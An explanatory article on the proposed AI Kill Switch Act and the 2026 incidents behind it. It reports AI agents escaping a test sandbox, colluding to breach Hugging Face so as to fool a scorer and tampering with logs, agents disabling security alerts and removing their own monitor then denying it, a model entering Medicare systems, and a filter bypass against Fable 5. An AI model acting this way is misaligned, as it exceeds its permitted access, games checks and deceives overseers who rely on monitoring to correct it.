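# The AI Kill Switch Act and Ted Lieu's push to pass it in the 2026 lame duck session

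## The bill, its sponsor and the lame duck session

On 9 November 2026, six days after the midterm elections, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass his AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) before its term ended. The bill would require the largest AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Lieu called this common sense and said "it can be done in a lame duck session", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A lame duck session is the few weeks after a November election when the outgoing Congress, including members who are retiring or have lost their seats, can still pass laws.

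Nine days later House Democrats elected Lieu unopposed as chair of their caucus, which includes all the party's House members. He won by acclamation, without a tallied vote, in a closed-door meeting, according to a Politico report that Political Wire quoted in *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026). Lieu has been vice chair since January 2023 and remains so until the 120th Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the date that Saxena (2026) gives in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*. Some coverage has already called him the new chair.

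The caucus chair will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. He sets the agenda for the caucus's weekly meetings, presides over them and creates task forces on legislation and party policy, according to the Daily Bruin's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026). This gives him a say in what Democrats push for, but the majority's leaders decide which bills the House votes on, and Republicans hold the majority throughout the lame duck session.

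The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), fifteen pages in draft, would give DHS, acting through the director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 90 days after enactment to write rules for covered companies. The rules would require these companies to maintain a working means of stopping their AI systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to respond in proportion, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary could also fine a company that defied the order. The bill would cover only companies and systems above high thresholds of revenue and computing cost. Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026, and at the end of November it was still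 in the House Homeland Security Committee.

Companies can already switch off models that run on their own servers, but the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that nothing currently requires developers to be able to intervene when a system starts to behave dangerously. The bill would require them to maintain that ability and would give the federal government the power to order them to use it.

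### The two sponsors

Lieu, who is 57, came to the United States from Taiwan at the age of three. He earned degrees in computer science and political science at Stanford and a law degree at Georgetown, then served as a lawyer in the Air Force before going into California politics. He has sat in the House since 2015 and represents part of Los Angeles County. In a 2023 profile, TIME counted only three members of Congress, out of 535, with computer science degrees.

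Lieu has used AI legislation to make a point before. In January 2023 he had ChatGPT write a resolution in his style urging Congress to regulate AI, and introduced it unedited. Later that year he made more conventional proposals to bar AI from launching a nuclear weapon by itself, limit facial recognition, and, with Representative Anna Eshoo, create a commission of experts to recommend how to regulate AI. He was fairly cautious about regulation then. He told TIME that Congress could legislate on "certain discrete problems", and that, unless it had to, the United States should avoid rules that would harm innovation if other countries were not adopting them.

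By November 2025 Lieu sounded much more urgent. In a talk in Los Angeles, he called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu TEDx Talk* (2025). He compared the situation to the 1930s, when more than 100 people died from a medicine containing antifreeze before the modern Food and Drug Administration took shape. The kill switch bill reflects some of that urgency and some of his earlier approach. Lieu describes the danger as catastrophic, but the bill still targets one discrete problem and leaves alone most of what an AI company does before an incident.

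Lieu has also worked with Republicans on AI. In the 118th Congress, he co-chaired the House's 24-member bipartisan AI task force, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The task force made more than 80 recommendations in December 2024, according to an article on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of Lieu's office. In April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act to carry out many of the recommendations. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the bill as a collection of more than 20 bipartisan proposals. Lieu has a different partner on the kill switch bill.

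Lieu's partner on the bill is Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who has represented the first district of Texas since January 2023. Moran, 52, spent two years at West Point and later earned business and law degrees at Texas Tech. Before Congress, he sat on the Tyler city council and was county judge of Smith County from 2016 to 2022, a job that in Texas mostly involves running the county government. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said when the bill came out. He described the bill as a matter of stewardship, with people keeping control over what they build, and as policy Congress could achieve.

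Moran's name on the bill matters more in the lame duck session than it might in January. Until then, Republicans decide what the Homeland Security Committee takes up and what reaches the floor, and they would have little reason to spend scarce time on a bill backed by only one Democrat, especially a member of the party's leadership. Lieu sits on Judiciary and Foreign Affairs, so he has no vote on the Homeland Security Committee.

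### How the bill could become law, and when it dies

A bill introduced in the House goes first to a committee responsible for its subject. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether to hold hearings and whether to schedule a markup. At a markup, members can amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House, a stage most bills never reach.

The House can vote on a bill once the committee approves it or the leadership decides to bypass the committee. An ordinary vote needs a simple majority. A faster procedure, suspension of the rules, limits debate and forbids floor amendments but needs two-thirds of those voting. House leaders use it for bills with wide support in both parties, and it is useful in December, when the schedule is crowded.

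The Senate must then pass the same text. A single senator can block quick passage by objecting, and ending debate when opponents want to continue it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. When time is short, sponsors in either chamber often try to attach their text to a larger bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the yearly defense policy bill, so that it does not need its own floor time.

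The bill then goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If he does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned and he cannot send it back. In that case the bill dies, which is called a pocket veto. This could happen to a bill that reaches the White House in the last days of December, because Congress may adjourn before the ten days run out. President Trump's attitude also matters in the longer run. Before the midterms he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, as Giella (2026) recalled in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, and they went on to lose both chambers.

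All of this has to happen before the Congress ends. Each Congress lasts two years, and the present one, the 119th, ends when its successor convenes on 3 January. Any bill that has not completed every step by then lapses, even if it has passed the House. A member can reintroduce the same text the next day, but the bill gets a new number, goes back to committee and needs fresh votes in both chambers.

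H.R. 9917 had 55 days between Lieu's interview and the deadline, with Thanksgiving and Christmas in between. Missing the deadline would end this bill but not necessarily the proposal. Democrats will control the House and the Senate in January, and Saxena reported that Lieu expects this to bring more hearings and votes on AI. His party, which does not control the schedule in the current Congress, will control it in the next one but will face a president who has promised to use his veto.

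### What it means to switch off an AI model

The words "kill switch" appear in the bill only in its title. The operative parts use the term "shutdown capability". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines nine terms, including "small business concern", but not "inference" or "model weights", although a company would have to be able to stop inference and, after an emergency order, preserve model weights.

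An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large collection of numbers, called model weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model's outputs are good. Training a leading model takes many specialized chips and a great deal of money, but the finished weights are just files that can be stored or transferred to another computer. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

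Running an AI model is called inference. A computer loads the model's weights, takes in an input, such as a question, and calculates an output. A chatbot repeats the calculation many times for a single answer because it produces text a small piece at a time. A model acts only while a computer is performing inference, which is why stopping inference comes first in the bill's list of things a company must be able to do.

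Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so a system that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. The bill identifies the systems it covers by the cost of the computing power used to develop them, and does not use the word "frontier".

Much of the worry behind the bill concerns AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running programs or using websites. Lieu described a change "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", and gave financial transactions, transportation and cyber defense and offense as examples. An agent is usually a model with some software around it. The model outputs an instruction, such as to open a file or send a request to a website. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next instruction. Each instruction requires inference,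 so cutting off inference stops the agent from making further decisions. It does not undo messages the agent has already sent, and programs the agent has already started may keep running.

Most people use the leading models as a hosted service. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet. Switching off a hosted model can therefore mean several things, and the bill lists more than one. The company can suspend a single account or a suspicious pattern of use. It can end access for all users, which might still leave its own staff running the model internally. Or it can stop inference altogether. The bill also lists shutting the system down as a separate action, without defining what this adds. None of these steps destroys the model, and a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights, so it could restart the system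 afterwards.

In June 2026 the developer Anthropic withdrew two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at short notice after the Commerce Department placed export controls on them. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including users the controls did not cover, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Later that month the department lifted the controls and the models came back.

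All of this assumes that the company controls every machine running the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a thief, or conceivably an AI system itself, could copy weights that a developer meant to keep private. In either case, the developer can turn off its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can keep using the model.

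## The incidents of 2026 cited for the bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Their announcement cited that breach and the Commerce Department's action in June against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lieu's office said the bill addressed both cases, and any later one in which a deployed model "goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails". "Goes rogue" refers to OpenAI's agents, which attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. "Insufficient guardrails" refers to Anthropic's models, which had done nothing similar but worried the government because of what people might do with them.

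### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents got into it during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof that the attack worked. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet and no approved channel between agents. It also left out some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only OpenAI model that Lieu's office named, played a smaller part.

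OpenAI had earlier warnings, according to its technical report on the incident. Agents in training runs had been leaving each other messages since May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and saw that the agents had internet access they should not have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The staff leading the response did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating.

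By 8 July agents were on the internet again. Some searched Hugging Face for material related to their tasks, and on 10 July one found login credentials that users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the units that process users' datasets. They took full control of at least one server, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained company credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They got from a single worker to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

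Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that sort through its security logs, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know whose model was behind the attack. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 logged events, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines.

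OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer checking whether the attack had affected its own data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's research network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of it. Security staff traced an alert from that day to ExploitGym. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, compared findings with Hugging Face and linked the agents to the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

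OpenAI began stopping the active test runs on 19 July and blocked all ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped, and they had locked away the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives. It then found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

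OpenAI had the power to stop these agents, which were running on systems it controlled. But it did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until eight days after it began, and the staff who looked into the June alert had decided not to stop anything. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but could not turn them off, and for a week it did not know whom to ask. These facts support monitoring and prompt reporting more than a legal duty to build an off switch. However, the ten days between OpenAI's alert and the last shutdown suggest that a company can own every machine involved and still need time to find everything it has to turn off.

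OpenAI (2026) described the breach in its July disclosure as an "unprecedented cyber incident". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media of "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It said capable agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company also said the incident had not affected customer data or its products, and promised stricter isolation, more monitoring and, when needed, slower work on capabilities.

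### What the agents were after

In *AI is already too powerful*, published on 14 August, Lieu (2026) explained the breach with a homework analogy. He wrote that the model went looking online for the answer key because it judged this the quickest way to pass, and that it broke out of its sandbox and took the key from Hugging Face's servers. He stressed that the model had no malice, which he thought should frighten people more. His account was a fair reading of what OpenAI had said by then. OpenAI's July disclosure described models that were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken in to get the test solutions.

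Twelve days after Lieu's article, outside investigators gave a different explanation. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days there and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

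Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw in the program did not allow the attack they had to carry out. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without solving the task. But from reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and to disqualify cheats. They sought records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR concluded that learning to fool the scorer, more than stealing an answer key, was the main motive for the attack.

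OpenAI had never switched on the check that worried them. As OpenAI itself noted, the agents did all of this without improving their scores.

Lieu's version is partly right. Greenblatt's summary of the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the search for solutions among the agents' lesser reasons. OpenAI's August account still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver, though it added that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. An agent looking only for an answer key would have had a reason to stop then, but these agents carried on because they were mistaken about how OpenAI would score them. If anything, this helps Lieu's argument for the bill. The agents also recruited each other. Of 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack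 began, more than 90% quickly joined in, and their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

Greenblatt's account mostly supports his point about malice. Greenblatt reported that the agents put some effort into making their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But the press release singled out the wrong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt estimated accounted for about 5% of the activity.

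METR also found that a large share of the agents' runs stopped simultaneously around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator it had identified. It does not know why. The attack had therefore lost much of its force before Hugging Face cut off access, and a week before OpenAI noticed anything.

OpenAI set the period that METR's investigators could examine and could redact non-public information, although METR said it had flagged any redaction important to its conclusions. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The timeline of who stopped what therefore comes largely from OpenAI alone, apart from the cutoff on 13 July, which Hugging Face also reported and the agents' records support.

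### The "insufficient guardrails" of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Lieu's term "guardrails" refers to the safeguards that keep a model from helping people do dangerous things. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

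Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of those filters. With their method, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that both models would be subject to export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The administration feared that hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards in the same way. Lieu wrote in his August article that the government had concluded the guardrails were insufficient to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents.

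Anthropic disputed that conclusion from the first day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern. It also said it knew of no harm from the bypass, which it called narrow, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. After more testing, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

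These findings come from Anthropic, which has a product to defend. The company added that the Commerce Department's own AI testing center had examined the safeguards before and after the changes Anthropic made in response, and agreed that they were extremely strong. That is hard to reconcile with Lieu's description, but the center's view, as Anthropic relayed it, was about the safeguards in general and did not address whether the government had been right to act on what it knew on 12 June.

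Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (IBTimes UK) reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a select group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Lutnick said that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests.

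Here too, the power to stop the system already existed. Anthropic had a working off switch, and the government made the company use it without any new law. Lieu objects to the means the government used, export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known time the US had used such powers in this way. Lieu wrote that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument", with no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

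That last part overstates it a little. Bove cited Politico's reporting that the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The partial return of Mythos 5 was another intermediate step. Lieu cited the pressure on OpenAI alongside the Anthropic case when the bill came out, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). So intermediate steps did exist, but they were informal requests and negotiated exceptions. Anthropic was closer to Lieu on the need for a proper process than its protest might suggest. Its June statement, six weeks before the bill appeared, said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments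 through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Later disclosures

Within two weeks of the bill's introduction, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a CNBC report. Lieu told CNBC that the hacks made passing the bill more urgent. His August article added an April case that did not involve a security test, in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire production database while trying to fix a credential problem.

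At that point, OpenAI had not yet found the breach that caused the most diplomatic trouble. On 18 June, one of its models was researching public healthcare costs in Australia when it got into non-public areas of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had evidence that the model reached personal records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reported that four Australian government systems were involved.

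OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and test activity because of the Hugging Face breach. An off switch would not have helped in June, because nobody at the company knew anything had gone wrong. OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Australia, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending the agencies a detailed report, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

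Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). His own officials also took days to act. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email on 11 September, alerted the national cybersecurity agency four days later and did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two much more recent cases from its internal work. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. On 6 October an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor during a coding job, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*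 (2026).

*OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, noted that OpenAI did not class these among its most severe incidents. Neither involved a break-in at another company. But they involve the weakness that the July breach exposed, because a company relies on monitoring to find out that it has something to shut down. They may also fit Lieu's warning about systems that "resist human intervention" more closely than the earlier cases do. OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or tended to avoid oversight, and said that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

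## Which companies, systems and incidents the bill covers

The text of the AI Kill Switch Act slightly predates the news most often given as the reason for it. The PDF on Lieu's website is stamped "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)". Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day, three days before it disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) gives most of these dates, but its headline is wrong, because Lieu and Moran did not introduce the bill until 23 July. The file's embedded data also contains an earlier date, 25 June, when Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline because of the export controls. If drafting had begun by then, the Anthropic dispute is more likely to have prompted it than anything OpenAI's agents did.

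The official House record of H.R. 9917 has the same short title and statement of purpose as the PDF. Broadband Breakfast, in an article that links to the official text, gave the same thresholds and quoted the same exclusion for testing. So the sponsors apparently did not change those passages in the ten days before introduction, even though they mentioned the breach in their announcement. The definitions were almost certainly written without knowledge of the breach, and the bill is hard to apply to it as a result.

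### The $100 million system and the $500 million company

A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price, as DHS determines it. Salaries and data do not count toward the threshold. The developer's actual spending does not matter either, so a company that trains models on its own chips cannot fall below the threshold by showing that its costs were low.

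Broadband Breakfast described the threshold as the cost of training, but the bill uses the word "developed", which could also include failed runs and experiments. The bill doesn't specify whether the cost of an expensive model counts toward a cheap model derived from it, or which date's prices DHS should use. If cloud computing gets cheaper, an existing system could drop below $100 million without anyone changing it.

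A "covered entity" must meet three requirements. It must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to outsiders through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a company from splitting itself up to stay below the revenue threshold.

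The bill applies only when all of these conditions are met, which some coverage got wrong. Yona wrote in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* that it would apply to AI firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue "or" models using $100 million of computing power. That would make the bill much broader, covering a lab that spent a billion dollars on training but had few customers, as well as an AI firm with large revenues but only modest models. The actual text excludes both.

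The definition does not require a covered entity to have developed anything, though the sponsors use the term "covered developers" in their announcement. A cloud company that sells access to somebody else's model could qualify if it earned enough from those sales. So could a software company with a popular product built on somebody else's model.

A more awkward problem with the revenue test is that the money has to come from "such technology", and it is unclear whether this means one system or all of a company's covered systems together. Suppose a developer releases a new model in March 2027, having earned nothing from it in 2026. If each system has to earn its own $500 million first, the bill would not cover this one until 2028 at the earliest, and by then most customers might be using its successor. If revenue from older systems counts, a large developer has to be able to shut down the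 new model from the start. The second reading makes more sense for a bill about the most powerful models. It also fits the duty to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which is not limited to the system that earned the money. But a company fighting an order would have an incentive to argue for counting each system separately.

These numbers might not last long anyway. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would have to "update by rule" the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider:

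- whether the cost of compliance might unduly burden small businesses
- the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities
- what the systems can do, how companies deploy them and how they make the model weights available
- anything else the Secretary thinks relevant

The bill does not limit how much the update can change. DHS could apparently halve the computing threshold or add a test based on what a system can do. A company the law didn't cover when the president signed it could be covered three months later. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* noted that this flexibility could help the rules keep pace with AI but would leave major decisions to DHS.

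DHS could not remove the exemption for a company that operates or offers a covered technology "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". The exemption has very little effect at the current thresholds, because a company earning half a billion dollars from a system almost always has business customers. If DHS lowered the revenue threshold, the exemption would protect universities and hobbyists. Read literally, it might also protect a company that sold subscriptions only for personal use, which the drafters probably did not intend.

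### Four kinds of covered incident

The bill defines four kinds of "covered incident." A company has to report any such incident to DHS, and DHS can issue an emergency order only after determining that one has occurred.

One covered incident is sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down a system. The bill does not specify who must do the interfering. An AI system that blocked the instruction would qualify, and it seems that an employee or a hacker who did the same would too.

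Another covered incident is conduct by the system that "a developer or operator" did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill defines neither "developer" nor "operator", but elsewhere it lists operators and users separately, so an ordinary customer is presumably not an operator. The wording therefore seems broad enough to cover misuse, such as a criminal using a hosted model to bring down a bank, because the developer would not have intended the damage even though the criminal did.

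Concealment also counts, meaning that the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

The last kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The text gives four examples:

- behaving contrary to instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context"
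- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorization
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorized access to its own model weights

The word "including" comes before the examples, so other unintended goals can count too.

The bill requires actual harm only for incidents involving deaths or economic damage. Fox News wrote that the thresholds place the emergency power far above a routine software failure. That is true of the ten-death threshold, but not obviously true of an unintended goal. Fox News also described loss of control as an unauthorized goal "in a high-stakes setting", although high stakes appear in only one of the bill's examples. Yona listed any threat to national security as a trigger, but the bill contains no such category.

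Roll Call reported that CISA would set rules for which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives CISA no explicit power to set them for incidents. The duty to update definitions applies only to "covered entity" and "covered technology." DHS would still have to interpret the incident definitions when deciding whether something qualified, but it could not rewrite them.

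### When a test gets out

These events count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion appears twice in the bill, once for covered incidents in general and again for loss of control. The bill defines red-teaming as testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws, but it does not define "structured testing".

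An exclusion like this makes sense because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and a company that had to tell the government every time they succeeded might test less. But it also leaves out much of the evidence for the danger, which comes from tests. In the sponsors' announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, cited advanced models that had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers "in controlled testing", but those attempts would not be covered incidents.

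The Hugging Face breach also began inside a test. OpenAI's first statement on the breach, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, described the models as "being internally tested" on a benchmark when they broke in. Fox News asked whether the breach would trigger the kill switch and answered "Probably not". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* said it "may not itself qualify". HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the law would not cover an episode "contained within a deliberate evaluation".

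The word "contained" in HotHardware's version is a problem because the agents got onto the public internet and ran their own code on the production servers of a company that had nothing to do with the test. DHS could argue that red-teaming requires a controlled environment and that the agents had left it. It could also argue that some of them were no longer really taking the test. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that its task had started as an exploit challenge and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

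OpenAI could reasonably argue that the incident happened during testing. The ExploitGym runs were still going, and "outside of testing" ordinarily means "not during a test". "Other structured testing" also does not require a controlled environment. TechRepublic's "may not" therefore seems about right, because OpenAI has the stronger argument but DHS would have some basis for disagreeing.

If DHS won that argument, the rest of its case would be easier to make. The agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, which looks like an unintended goal in a fairly high-stakes context, and DHS would not have to prove $100 million in damage. DHS might also be able to show concealment. METR found that agents had tried to tamper with logs to trick the scorer, although a scorer is not obviously a "monitoring mechanism".

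DHS would also have to show that the bill covers the model. OpenAI described the unreleased research model behind most of the activity as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the research model may well have passed the computing threshold. The bill would not cover it if each system has to be available to third parties, but would if OpenAI's commercial models make the company a covered entity for everything it runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. DHS could rely on that activity without settling whether the bill covers unreleased models, but it would still have to deal with the exclusion for testing.

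Other tests have gone wrong in ways that are harder to classify. OpenAI has described an evaluation at Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models, in which a configuration mistake gave the models access to the public internet. The environment was never properly closed, so the models didn't have to break out. It is hard to call that environment controlled, but the evaluation was plainly a structured test of some kind.

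The bill's exclusion for testing may not apply to training, which is meant to change a model rather than find its flaws. OpenAI says agents first left each other messages on 12 May, during a training run, and that two weeks later one of them obtained internet access it should not have had. Getting around network restrictions looks a lot like altering "safety restrictions without the authorization" of the developer. The bill might therefore cover the relatively harmless behavior in May but probably not the July attack on another company.

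An OpenAI team noticed some of the May behavior late that month. If it had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, and DHS would have heard by about the middle of June, nearly four weeks before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. That assumes the model had already used enough computing power to qualify. It also assumes that noticing odd messages amounts to becoming "aware of a covered incident", which OpenAI would surely dispute.

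It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the Australian case, because OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and test activity. The bill would not apply if the model was taking a structured test when it got into the Medicare site, but it might if the model was in training. In that case, a report to DHS would have been due around the end of August, 15 days after OpenAI found out. The bill would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

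### An agent that turns off its monitor

The two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October fit the definitions much better. One agent switched off security alerts. The other removed its own monitor and then denied it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) also reported the denial. Neither agent was being tested. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) described the work as routine coding tasks.

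The bill's examples of loss of control include subverting a monitoring mechanism and altering safety restrictions without authorization. It is less clear whether concealment applies, because the agent that lied did so to a programmer and the definition covers hiding things from a mechanism. But removing a monitor does hide whatever the agent does next. Assuming the models met the coverage tests, both cases look reportable. If OpenAI had noticed each one on the day it happened, its reports would have been due on 18 and 21 October.

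OpenAI could still object, because loss of control depends on the system's goal. These agents may have had the intended goal of finishing the job, even though they used means nobody had approved. The drafters evidently thought subverting a monitor was enough, since they listed it, but strictly speaking it is an example of pursuing an unintended goal and not a separate test.

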